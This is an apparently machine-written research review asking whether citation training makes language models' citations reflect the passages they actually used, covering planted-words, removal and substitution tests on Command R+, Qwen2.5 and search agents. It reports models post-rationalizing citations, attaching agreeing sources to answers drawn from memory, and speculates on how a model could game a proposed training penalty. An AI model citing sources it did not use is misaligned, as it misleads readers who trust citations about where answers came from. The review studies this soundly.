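# Does training language models to cite evidence make their citations causally grounded?

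## What a citation claims and how its causal link is tested

Citation training teaches a language model to attach references, in a fixed format, to the statements it writes. Developers use it mostly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search component finds passages relevant to a question and a language model uses them as input when writing an answer. The passages can supply recent or specialised facts that the model never learned, and the references let a reader check the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that this arrangement assumes, without verification, that the cited document causally influenced the statement next to it.

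A citation is structured when a program can read it. Suppose someone asks when the Corvale Bridge, an invented example, opened. The search returns passage 1, from a local history ("The Corvale Bridge opened in 1931"), and passage 2, about the town's trams. The model writes, "The Corvale Bridge opened in 1931 [1]." The bracketed number is one common format. For a single long document, the marker may instead give the index of a sentence, and for a table, a row and column. If another program will process the answer, the model may fill in a field of a JSON record (a text format of named values), such as "source": 1. In each case, software can confirm that the marker is well formed and points to something that exists.

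Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, describe the general case as a list of statements, each with its own set of cited passages. They say that references should fully support every statement, and that each reference should directly support the statement it accompanies. A system can meet both requirements without having used the passages.

### Support and use

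The marker after the sentence about the bridge may lead readers to believe that passage 1 backs the date and that the model got the date from that passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the marker "a promise about provenance" in the second sense. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define the two properties separately. A citation is correct, or supported, if the cited document backs the statement. It is faithful, or causally grounded, if the document is among those the model received, backs the statement and also had a causal impact on it.

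*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws a related distinction. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support an output, while contributive attribution finds sources that influenced it, which in that paper are mainly training data. *ContextCite* (2024) applied the distinction to passages in a model's input, which is the sense that matters for citations.

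Support and use can each be present or absent, which gives four cases for the bridge.

| Does the passage support the statement? | Did the model use the passage? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model takes 1931 from passage 1 and cites passage 1. |
| Yes | No | The model remembers 1931 from training, writes it down and cites passage 1 because the passage agrees. |
| No | Yes | Passage 1 also mentions that building work began in 1928. The model confuses the two dates, writes that the bridge opened in 1928 and cites passage 1. |
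| No | No | The model remembers 1931 and cites the tram passage because the bridge's name occurs there. |

A model that cites an agreeing passage for a date it learned in training is post-rationalizing, which means attaching a fitting citation to a statement that came from somewhere else. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the question of Germany's capital. A model that takes the answer from document 1, which says "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and a model that already had the answer from training both write "Berlin [1]", so comparing the output with the document can't distinguish them. The confused date is the opposite case, because a corroborative method would reject passage 1 as a source for 1928, while a contributive method would identify it. An engineer looking for the origin of the error therefore needs the contributive method.

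For a single date in a short passage, it is enough that the cited passage supports the answer, because a reader who opens passage 1 will find the date there however the model produced it. Support is less adequate when the documents are hard to read. Wallat and colleagues give legal search and medical question answering as fields where checking a statement against its source takes a nuanced understanding of the source, so the reader relies on the system having read it properly. Support is also less adequate when the passages disagree, since a model that fixes its answer first and then looks for a passage that agrees will find one even if three others contradict it. Such a passage is still evidence, because a reliable history that gives 1931 supports that date however the model chose it, so *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) overstates the problem when it calls the passage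 "evidence lacking confirmatory power". But the reader can no longer be sure that different evidence would have led to a different answer.

### What readers do with citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) paid 303 people to ask ten questions of their own on a website that answered using ChatGPT. Participants were randomly shown answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant web pages or pages taken from other participants' questions. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. In a regression that controlled for demographics, trust was 0.39 points higher when an answer had citations, but 0.27 points of that gain were lost when the citations were random. Even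 irrelevant citations therefore raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points or so.

Participants checked citations, by moving the mouse over a marker to display the web address, in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), although 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did so at least once. They trusted the answers they checked less than the others. Average trust in checked answers with random citations was 7.55, not statistically different from trust in answers without citations. Checking may not have caused the lower trust, because participants chose when to check, and Ding and colleagues had expected people who already doubted an answer to check it more often.

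In the experiment, even the relevant citations came from a web search that the site ran on ChatGPT's finished answer, so no citation had influenced the text beside it. Participants still trusted the cited answers more. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US participants, also found that reference links raised trust in AI search results, and that it made no difference whether the links were valid. So readers seldom check whether a cited source supports the text, and they have no way to check whether it influenced the text.

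### What the order of writing allows

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the input and on the tokens already written. In "The Corvale Bridge opened in 1931 [1]" the marker comes last, so it cannot have caused the date. Write q for the question, A for the passages, s for the statement and c for the marker. The probability of the whole sentence splits into two factors:

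P(s, c | q, A) = P(s | q, A) × P(c | s, q, A)

The first factor covers what the model states given the question and the passages. The second covers which passage it cites once the statement is written. The marker can therefore affect later sentences but not the statement it follows. It can still correctly identify the statement's source, because passage 1 may have caused both the date and the choice of "[1]".

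Training can therefore improve the causal link in two ways. It can change the first factor by making the statement depend more on the passages, so that a model that still cites the best-matching passage will more often cite the one it used. It can also change the second factor by making the marker point to the passage the model used. The same weights compute both factors, and training aimed at one may well change the other, so a researcher has to measure them separately.

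Training a model to rely more on its passages also makes it copy more of their mistakes. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that relying on a misleading passage when the right answer had to come from memory raised errors by up to about 70%, compared with about 30% for relying on memory when the passage held the answer. Training a model to report its sources more accurately doesn't affect its answers in this way, but the model needs an honest way to handle statements that came from memory. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a faithful model should cite itself for such statements or leave the citation out. A format that requires a citation after every sentence, as Khan and Bhuyan's prompt does, doesn't allow this.

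Some systems select evidence before they write. The survey *From Matching to Generation* (2024) describes one, "Attribute First, then Generate", which picks out details of the source texts and writes each sentence from them. The citation then precedes the statement and can influence it. If the software also hides the unselected text while the model writes, that text cannot contribute to the sentence, but the model's memory still can. For example, a model may select passage 1 and then write 1931 because it had learned the date in training. Selecting evidence first also guarantees little when the other passages stay in view. Command R+, a model built for RAG, predicts which documents to cite before it writes its answer, yet when Wallat and colleagues copied a few words into other passages, its citations often moved to those passages.

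This reordering can also improve support only slightly. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) compares a summarisation system that selects evidence first with an otherwise identical variant that assigns citations after writing. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement, was similar in the two versions (79 against 84). They differed in coverage, because the variant found no sufficiently good citation for 11% of its sentences.

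### Three interventions on one question

An answer alone doesn't show whether a passage influenced it, so the tests change the input, run the model again and compare the results. The bridge question can illustrate all three main kinds of change. The table gives invented probabilities for three situations: passage 1 is the only source of the date, passage 2 repeats the date, or the model can produce the date from its training.

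| Invented probabilities | Only source | Repeated fact | Remembered fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1931", all passages present | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| "1931", passage 1 removed | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Removal score of passage 1 | 2.94 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| "1931", passages 1 and 2 removed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| "1931" after every passage that gave 1931 now gives 1947 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| "1947" after the same change | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

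#### Removal

The removal test, also called context ablation, takes a passage out and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. *AttriBoT* (2024) gives the usual formula, the leave-one-out score. For a response R, a question Q and a context C, the score of passage i is

log P(R | Q, C) − log P(R | Q, C without passage i)

If passage 1 is the only source of the answer, its score in natural logarithms is log 0.95 − log 0.05, or 2.94, which means that removing the passage makes the answer 19 times less likely. Scoring every passage takes one run of the model with the full context and one more for each passage, which requires a lot of computation when the context is long.

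A high score is good evidence that the model relied on the cited passage, but a low score is hard to interpret, as the other two columns show. When passage 2 repeats the date, removing passage 1 changes almost nothing, even though the model could get the date only from the passages. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.05, which shows that the model depended on them.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in long documents with charts and tables. For 19.5% of the test questions in one benchmark, a second location outside the officially annotated one also established a required fact. Across four models, 41–56% of the correct answers to such questions stayed correct when the researchers covered the annotated location, but not when they covered every copy. The effect is large, though the samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per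 model. Yuan and colleagues also point out that removing evidence cannot show which copy the model read, which is what a marker is supposed to report. Covering one copy shows only whether that copy was necessary, and covering all of them shows only whether the answer depends on the fact.

A passage can also score low because the model learned the same fact in training, and removing the passage from the input leaves that fact in the weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, deliberately created this overlap by fine-tuning models on a set of cybersecurity texts and then placing passages from those texts in the input. After the fine-tuning, scores shifted downwards for the three tested methods that score passages by the probability of the response. They also tried to use the scores from four methods to distinguish passages the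 model had learned from those it had not, but the best result was 52% correct, where guessing gives 50%.

The effect also appears with knowledge that models learned during ordinary training. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examines how six systems answer questions about research when the input contains a list of papers. Replacing a closely related paper on the list cut the rate of hedged answers by 47 percentage points if the model did not remember that paper, and by 14 points if it did.

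A low score for a remembered fact does not prove that the model ignored the passage, either. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* uses a probe, a small classifier trained to identify where an answer came from using the model's internal signals. When memory and the passage were each enough to answer the question, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. A probe is indirect evidence and can err, but this result suggests that a model may use a passage even when it would have given the same answer without it.

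#### Value substitution

A researcher can also falsify the fact instead of deleting it. Abbas and colleagues take a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles, and have the model answer again. If the model reports the false value, it followed the passages, and if it repeats the original, it answered from memory. Answers that contain both values or neither count as undecided. They exclude values that also appear in the question, because the question must stay unchanged.

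Substitution still works when a fact is repeated, because it changes all the copies together. In the repeated-fact column, the model switches to 1947 with probability 0.95. Substitution is also more informative than removal when the model remembers the fact. The invented model in the last column mostly still answers 1931, but another model could remember the date equally well, have the same removal score of 0.04, and switch to 1947 almost every time.

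A drawback of substitution is that it changes the situation under study. In the original run, the passage and the model's memory agreed, but in the edited run they conflict. A model may take a date from the passage when the two agree and fall back on memory when they don't. The test therefore measures which source the model follows when they conflict. We can reasonably infer from this what produced the original answer, but the test doesn't measure it directly.

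#### Planted words

Wallat and colleagues introduced the planted-words test, which checks whether the citation marker can change while the stated fact stays the same. After the model answers, the researcher copies a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement, then runs the model again. In the bridge example, the researcher might add "bridge opened in 1931" to the end of the tram passage. Suppose the model still writes 1931 with probability 0.95, but the probability that it cites the tram passage rises from 0.01 to 0.35 (these figures are also invented). The matching words have then made the model more likely to cite the tram passage, even though the local history is still in the input and still supports the date.

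Khan and Bhuyan's model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

If the citation marker moves to the passage with the planted words, this shows that surface overlap can steer the choice of marker. It does not quite show that the model cited a passage it had not used, because the planted words were in the input while the model was writing and may have contributed to the new answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the insertion doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that confirming this would require examining the model's internal states. A marker that stays put is, on its own, only weak evidence of causal grounding. A model could answer from memory, then choose citations by reading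 the passages carefully for meaning, and pass every planted-words test without a single causally grounded citation.

### Where training comes in

Work on citations uses three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights to make example outputs more probable. Preference training uses pairs of outputs for the same input and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a scoring rule rewards them, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the output directly, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one. WebGPT and GopherCite, two of the early citing systems in the survey by Li and colleagues, combined SFT with reinforcement learning.

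None of these methods improves the causal link unless the examples or rewards contain information about it. The sentence "The Corvale Bridge opened in 1931 [1]" is the same string of tokens whether a model takes the date from the passage or from memory, so a model can learn to produce it either way. An entailment model, a classifier that scores whether one text follows from another, would give the sentence the same reward in both cases. The results of an intervention can differ between the two cases and can be used as training data.

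Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained on such data to improve only how a model reports what it relied on. Their method, CREDIT, has a model answer a question with a piece of outside information in the input, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, and end with a line naming what it relied on. The model then answers four more times without that information. The information counts as influential if the model first gave the answer the information pointed to, then gives that answer at most once in the four further tries. It does not count if the model still gives that answer three or four times. CREDIT rewrites the last line to match this measurement, leaves the reasoning and answer unchanged, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

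For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy in reporting the influence of user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing gives 0.50. As a control, Zhou and colleagues trained the same model on the same kind of closing lines but shuffled them among the examples. Its accuracy was 0.50, so it had learned to write the line but not when the line is true. With unshuffled lines, accuracy also improved on longer passages written to argue for false answers, from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 over three training runs.

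CREDIT did not make the model less suggestible. Given a wrong suggestion, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 59% of the time before training and 57% after, so its reports of what influenced it improved while the influence itself stayed about the same. Because the labels come from removing passages, they also have that method's limitation with facts the model already remembers. A passage that the model read and agreed with is labeled as having no influence whenever the model would have given the same answer without it.

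## Command R+ and three search agents: do citations follow planted words?

A developer can train a model to cite, or train it only to answer correctly and hope its citations improve too. Researchers have run the planted-words test on both kinds of model. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to produce cited answers. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test, with a control, on three search agents whose training rewards did not depend on citations.

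### Planting words in Command R+'s passages

Wallat and colleagues used 1,444 questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia pages answer. They split Wikipedia into 100-token passages and put the page title at the start of each. For each question, the keyword-based ranking method BM25 picked 30 passages, the neural model ColBERT v2 reordered them, and Command R+ received the top five.

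Cohere's prompt has the model work in four steps. It predicts which passages are relevant, predicts which it will cite, writes an answer without citations, and then rewrites it with citations. The model therefore adds citations only after it has written a full answer. They attach to short spans, typically a name or phrase of about four tokens, and each span cites three passages on average.

Command R+ often departed from its own plan. It cited every passage it had selected in the second step for 820 questions, but only some of them for 522. Wallat and colleagues take this mismatch as a reason to doubt the citations. It is a weak one, since a model could select a passage as a candidate and then find that the answer doesn't need it. The planting experiment provides better evidence:

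1. Command R+ answers a question with citations.
2. The researchers copy one cited span from the answer and append it to a different passage.
3. Command R+ answers the question again, with the edited passage in its input.
4. If the same span appears in the new answer, the researchers check whether its citations now include the edited passage. If the span does not appear, they discard the case.

They did this with three kinds of passage. The first came from a search for an unrelated question, and they added it to the end of the list. The second was a passage that Command R+ had predicted to be relevant but had not cited, and the third was one it had cited for a different span. For the second and third kinds, the edited version replaced the original.

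| Passage that received the words | Second runs | Span came back | Edited passage cited for it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different span | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

One question asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. Command R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then gave the model another passage, about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with the words "Carl Weathers" added at the end. The model gave the same answer and cited passages 1, 2 and the Nixon passage.

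### What "up to 57%" counts

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations "lack faithfulness". This figure comes from 476 second runs in which the span reappeared and the edited passage had been relevant but uncited. Command R+ cited the edited passage in 273 of them. The figure measures how the model responds to a particular edit, so it doesn't estimate how many citations in ordinary use are post-rationalized.

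It also doesn't show that the model's original citations were unfounded. Command R+ can cite several passages for one span, so it can add the edited passage and keep the others, as it did for Carl Weathers. Passages 1 and 2 may well have supplied the name. The citation of the Nixon speech is clearly bad and suggests that the model chooses citations partly by matching words, but a model that does this can still often cite the passage it used.

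The difference between 12% and 57% also complicates the matching explanation. If Command R+ only matched words, the subject of the surrounding passage would hardly matter, but the model followed the planted words almost five times as often when they appeared in a passage it had already judged relevant. Position may explain part of this, because the unrelated passage always came last and Command R+ tends to cite earlier passages. But a relevant passage also gives the planted words a context. "Carl Weathers" comes much closer to answering the question at the end of a passage about the *Rocky* films than at the end of a speech by Nixon.

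Wallat and colleagues checked whether the edited passages could have supplied the answers. In the 273 cases behind the 57%, Command R+ produced the span 57 times when given only the edited passage, and 111 times when given all the passages it had originally cited for the span. They conclude that most of the edited passages do not contain the claim. That is probably right, but the check is noisy. Command R+ failed to reproduce the span in more than half the cases even with the originally cited passages, so a failure is only weak evidence that a passage lacks the claim.

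The experiment also lacks a second run without planted words. Command R+ cites about three of its five passages for each span, so a relevant passage that it left out the first time may have come close to being cited. Unless the model's output is fully deterministic, it could cite that passage by chance in a second run, even with no words planted.

### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They gave it five passages per question and told it to use only those passages, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. The one-citation rule makes the result easier to interpret than in the original experiment, because an edited passage can gain a sentence's citation only by replacing the passage that the model cited before.

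Khan and Bhuyan took the four consecutive words with the most characters from each cited sentence and appended them to another passage. After the second run, they looked for the sentence that best matched the original and checked its citation. Two sentences counted as a match only if they shared at least 30% of their combined distinct words.

In the Heath Ledger example, the four planted words, "Heath Ledger plays the", come at the end of a summary of the cartoon episode "Christmas with the Joker". The summary otherwise mentions neither Ledger nor *The Dark Knight*. The article on Ledger, which says that he played the Joker in the film, stayed in the input, so a careful reader would have kept the first citation. But the example is less clear-cut than the Nixon speech, because a passage about the Joker that ends with those four words comes close to stating the answer.

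To find out how much of the effect comes from the planted words, Khan and Bhuyan compare each result with a control, in which the words are absent. They call the difference the attributable rate:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The control rate depends on which passage receives the words and on what counts as citing it. Khan and Bhuyan's main measure uses a retrieved passage that the original answer did not cite, so the control rate is 0 by construction. Removing the four words restores the original input. Because the model always picks the most probable next token, it then reproduces its original answer, which did not cite the passage. Khan and Bhuyan checked this reasoning on 10,720 records and found six exceptions, all from answers that contain the same sentence twice.

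If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate is 100% for passages that the original answer already cites for another sentence, because each has a citation before any planting. On NaturalQuestions, the model cited the edited passage somewhere in 58 of 69 answers (84%), compared with 69 of 69 in the control. The attributable rate is therefore −15.9 percentage points. The edit caused a net loss of citations, so the 84% alone is not evidence of post-rationalization.

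If only the citation on the matching sentence counts, the control rate falls to about 0 and the effect reappears, at 10.6 to 19.7 points across four datasets. Wallat and colleagues counted citations for the selected span, so the 100% control rate does not undermine their 55% figure.

Inserting a passage from an unrelated question changes the input even without planted words, so it required new control runs. The study's four models cited such a passage in 17 of 7,625 control cases (0.2%).

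### How often the untrained model follows the words

Khan and Bhuyan used about 500 questions from each of four datasets. NaturalQuestions (NQ), QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web pages. These are the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any search training:

| Passage that received the words | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
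| Retrieved but uncited | 14.0% (52/371) | 9.1% (29/319) | 14.8% (64/433) | 2.9% (25/864) |
| From an unrelated question | 10.8% | 4.4% | 7.6% | 2.1% |

The reported summary of the Wikipedia results, roughly one cited sentence in seven, fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is one in eleven. All the models tested had much lower rates on RAGTruth. This could be because its passages are not from Wikipedia or because its answers are longer, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, a model's rate depends on the dataset.

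The 14.0% on NQ is not comparable with the 57% for Command R+, although the questions come from the same source. The first figure required displacing a citation, which is harder than joining a list of citations, as the second required. Khan and Bhuyan also kept all their runs, while Wallat and colleagues left out those in which the span did not return. If all 702 second runs are counted, the 273 positive cases for Command R+ make 39% instead of 57%. The models, prompts and ways of choosing words differ too.

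The share of citations that are not causally grounded could be lower or higher than 14.0%. It could be lower because a model may take an answer from the passage it first cites and still switch to another when the planted words appear. It could be higher because a model that answers from memory and cites carefully passes the test. Abbas and colleagues measured a different quantity. They falsified facts in the passages and found that the same model took 8.2% of the testable claims from memory.

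### What the search agents learned to do

A search agent decides when to query a search engine, reads the results and continues until it is ready to answer. Khan and Bhuyan chose three agents whose developers had trained them from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so that each agent could be compared with the original model.

The agent in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the simplest reward, which it earns only when its final answer exactly matches the reference answer. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards word overlap between the two answers. If there is no overlap, the agent still gets 0.1 for using the right format, which has tags around its reasoning, searches and answer but no citations.

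The third agent, *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has a reward that comes closer to citation. Before answering, the agent copies relevant evidence word for word from its search results. A separate model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then tries to answer the question from the copied text. R-Search earns one reward for its own answer, another for how well the second model answers, and a third for correct formatting. The second reward favours evidence that is sufficient for the answer, but it does not depend on whether R-Search used that evidence. An agent that could already answer the question without searching could therefore earn this reward by finding a passage that agrees with its answer.

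There are reasons to expect such training to improve citations, and reasons to expect that it won't. One reason to expect an improvement is that many of the training questions are too hard to answer from memory. Before training and without search results, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 3.8% of the questions in MuSiQue, the dataset that ReSearch trained on. The trained agent answered 22.3% with search. An agent has to use what it retrieves to earn most of the available reward, so training might make its answers depend more on the passages.

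The argument against this is that a correct-answer reward doesn't depend on where the answer came from. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-G1* that it gives equal credit to an answer from memory, an answer from retrieved evidence, and an answer from memory after a needless search. For questions the model can already answer, the reward therefore doesn't encourage it to rely on the passages. Whether or not the reward changes how much the model relies on them, it doesn't favor one citation marker over another.

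In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether the reasoning after each search result was grounded in that result. On NQ, a version of Search-R1 and another agent, DeSA, gave nearly the same share of correct answers (48% and 47%), but their scores for grounded reasoning were 0.69 and 0.26. This gap illustrates how little the reward constrains the way an agent handles evidence. The scores rate the text of the reasoning, so they do not establish which evidence caused an answer, and they do not measure citations.

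### The agents compared with their base model

Khan and Bhuyan gave the base model and the agents identical prompts and passages. For each dataset, they then subtracted the base model's attributable rate from the agent's, a comparison known as a difference-in-differences:

DiD = Attr(agent) − Attr(base model)

The table shows the difference between each agent and its base model, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, for words planted in a retrieved but uncited passage. A negative number means that the agent's citations follow planted words less often than its base model's.

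| Agent | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | −1.2 (−6.9 to 4.2) | +4.3 (−0.5 to 9.7) | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.2) | +1.3 (−0.5 to 3.0) |
| ReSearch | +0.1 (−3.9 to 4.2) | −1.6 (−5.1 to 2.3) | −1.2 (−4.9 to 2.5) | +0.8 (−0.7 to 2.2) |
| R-Search | +0.7 (−4.6 to 5.0) | +3.1 (−1.4 to 7.3) | +3.8 (−0.3 to 8.0) | +3.0 (1.2 to 4.8) |

Search-R1 and ReSearch show no consistent change. R-Search has a higher rate than its base model on all four datasets, but the difference is statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where the rate rises from 2.9% to 5.9% (p = 0.002 after correction for testing three agents). A strict further correction for testing on four datasets would raise the p-value to 0.008, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.

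The finding is still fragile. It is no longer significant when the planted words go into a passage from an unrelated question (+1.8 points, p = 0.063), or when a citation anywhere in the answer counts (+2.3 points, p = 0.224). R-Search also produced usable answers to 346 RAGTruth questions, compared with 291 for the base model, so the two rates come from somewhat different sets of questions. If choosing a source is hard for the extra questions, they would raise R-Search's rate even if training did not change how it cites.

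Training in copying evidence might make an agent more attentive to passages that contain the words of its answer, but nobody has tested this. Comparing R-Search with the other two agents can't isolate the effect, because R-Search differs from them in its training questions as well as its rewards.

### How much the null result rules out

Khan and Bhuyan estimate that their samples gave them an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, which is large relative to the starting rates. On NQ and HAGRID, a 7-point drop would halve the base model's rate. On RAGTruth, a drop that large was impossible because the rate started at only 2.9%.

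The confidence intervals rule out the possibility that the effect of the planted words disappeared, so we can be confident that training for correct answers did not eliminate it in this setting. But the intervals include a fall from 14.0% to 7.1% for Search-R1 on NQ and from 9.1% to 4.0% for ReSearch on QAMPARI, and improvements that large would matter in practice. The claim in the paper's introduction that training for correct answers "teaches it nothing about citing honestly" is therefore stronger than the data support.

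The agents never learned to cite during their search training, so any ability to write citations comes from the base model. The experiment can therefore show whether citing improves as a by-product of better answering, but not what happens when training rewards the citations themselves. The Command R+ results don't show this either, because Wallat and colleagues tested only the finished model and had no version without citation training to compare it with.

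#### The agents were not searching

Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' searches and gave every model the same five passages. This kept differences in search results from affecting the citations, but it took the agents out of the format they had trained in. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the NQ questions and 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 30% and 37% for the base model. It also broke the citation format more often. Khan and Bhuyan suspect that it declined where it would normally have searched again. The test covers only the questions that remained, and if Search-R1 skipped the hardest ones to cite for, its rate looks better than it should.

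Search-R1 behaves differently in its usual setting. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) let it search a collection to which they had added copies of a false claim. With eight copies, Search-R1 switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 61% for the 7-billion-parameter model it was trained from. It also declined to answer 5 to 15 points less often than that model on seven question sets, the reverse of what Khan and Bhuyan saw.

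The copies filled the top search results, and Search-R1 stopped searching sooner, after 1.9 searches on average instead of 2.5. Many runs therefore never reached the passage with the correct answer. Yang and colleagues did not test citations, but the fixed-passage test cannot detect effects that come from changes in how the agent searches. An agent might also learn to look for a second source before it answers, and the test would miss that improvement too.

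#### Training changed several things at once

Each agent received further training that the base model did not, and that training involved retrieved text and used reinforcement learning. Khan and Bhuyan had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, and they call adding such a model the most valuable step a follow-up could take. Without it, the study cannot show whether reinforcement learning made R-Search worse. The null results are also hard to interpret, because further training of any kind might weaken a model's citing while the reward strengthens it, leaving a difference near zero.

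Search-R1 also trained on questions from NQ. None of the agents trained on questions from the other three datasets, and Search-R1 shows no improvement on them.

#### Citing the edited passage may be obedience

The words the researchers appended are now part of the passage. The researchers prompted the models to answer only from the passages and to cite something after every sentence. A model that finds "Heath Ledger plays the" in a passage about the Joker and cites that passage may be following these instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this alternative explanation but have not checked by hand how many cases it fits.

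Obedience is a less plausible explanation for the passages from unrelated questions, because the surrounding text seldom helps the four words state the claim. The base model still followed the words in those passages, at between half and three quarters of the rate for retrieved passages. As a rough estimate, simple word matching can therefore account for much of the effect in Qwen2.5. For Command R+, the rate for unrelated passages was only about a fifth of the rate for relevant ones, so obedience could explain a larger part of the 57%.

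This ambiguity also affects the comparison between the agents and their base model. Search training could make an agent more willing to accept whatever its passages contain, which would raise its score on the planted-words test. It could also make the agent less inclined to answer from memory and find a citation afterwards, which might lower the score. The two effects could cancel out.

This test mainly measures the choice of marker, so it could easily miss the effect if search training made the agents' statements depend more on the passages, as hard questions should encourage. Using value substitution before and after the training would be a better way to check for this effect.

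### Planted words as a training penalty

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that developers who want causally grounded citations will have to reward them, and they suggest turning their test into a penalty. During reinforcement learning, the software would plant a few words from the model's answer in a passage the answer did not cite, then run the model again. If the citation moved to that passage, the model would lose reward. The check needs no human labels or judge model, but it requires an extra run for each answer tested. Khan and Bhuyan have not trained a model this way.

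The penalty would give training a signal that a correct-answer reward lacks, and it would probably make stray words less likely to change what a model cites. It would do less for causal grounding, because a model that answers from memory could avoid the penalty just by choosing its citations more carefully.

A model could also avoid the penalty in easier ways. Khan and Bhuyan always put the planted words at the end of the passage, so a model could learn to ignore the last few words of every passage. Random positions would prevent this, but the model might still learn to spot sentence fragments that don't fit their surroundings. The penalty would also sometimes apply to a reasonable citation. In the invented Corvale example, the four-word phrase "bridge opened in 1931" supports the date when it appears in a passage about Corvale. A developer would have to exclude such cases or risk teaching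 the model to avoid passages that support its statements.

Khan and Bhuyan recommend the same test for evaluating models. A developer who used it in training would need a different test for evaluation, because a low score might only mean that the model had learned to pass this one. Value substitution would be a natural choice, since learning to ignore planted words does not help a model pass it.

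A reward can also target the statement instead of the marker. Cheng and colleagues delete the retrieved text from an agent's input and check whether its answer changes. They use the results to train a probe that estimates, from the model's internal signals, how much each new answer relies on the evidence. A correct answer after a search earns more reward when the estimated reliance is high and the model probably could not have answered from memory. This encourages the agent to use evidence when it needs it, but the reward treats all the retrieved text as one block, so it doesn't help the agent decide which passage to cite.

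## LongCite and the benchmarks: what training on cited examples improves

Unlike the tests of Command R+ and the search agents, studies of citation training compare models with and without it. But they measure whether the cited passages support the answer, not whether the model used them.

### From human ratings to an automatic score

Two early systems learned to cite from human judgments. OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, learned to query a search engine, collect snippets and refer to them in its answers. DeepMind's GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, answers a question and then quotes a source word for word as evidence. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite's training. Raters saw pairs of answers with their quotes and chose the better answer. They also marked whether each answer was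 plausible and whether the quote supported it, meaning that it convinced them the whole answer was true. The researchers trained the model first on the answers that passed both checks, then by reinforcement learning with a reward based on predictions of the raters' preferences.

GopherCite learned the format quickly, copying its quotes exactly about 75% of the time after 60 steps of fine-tuning. In the final evaluation, raters found 80% of its answers to a subset of NaturalQuestions both plausible and supported. The figure was 67% for a subset of ELI5, a set of questions that ask for explanations.

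The raters saw only the question, the answer and the quote, so they could not reward the model for having used the quote to write the answer. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method "makes no attempt to guarantee" that the evidence is the reason for the claim. GopherCite writes the answer before the quote, so the quote cannot have influenced the answer.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with an entailment model. Its benchmark, ALCE, has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, and ALCE's two citation scores became the usual measure of citation quality.

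- **Citation recall** is 1 for a statement if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0. The score for an answer is the average over its statements.
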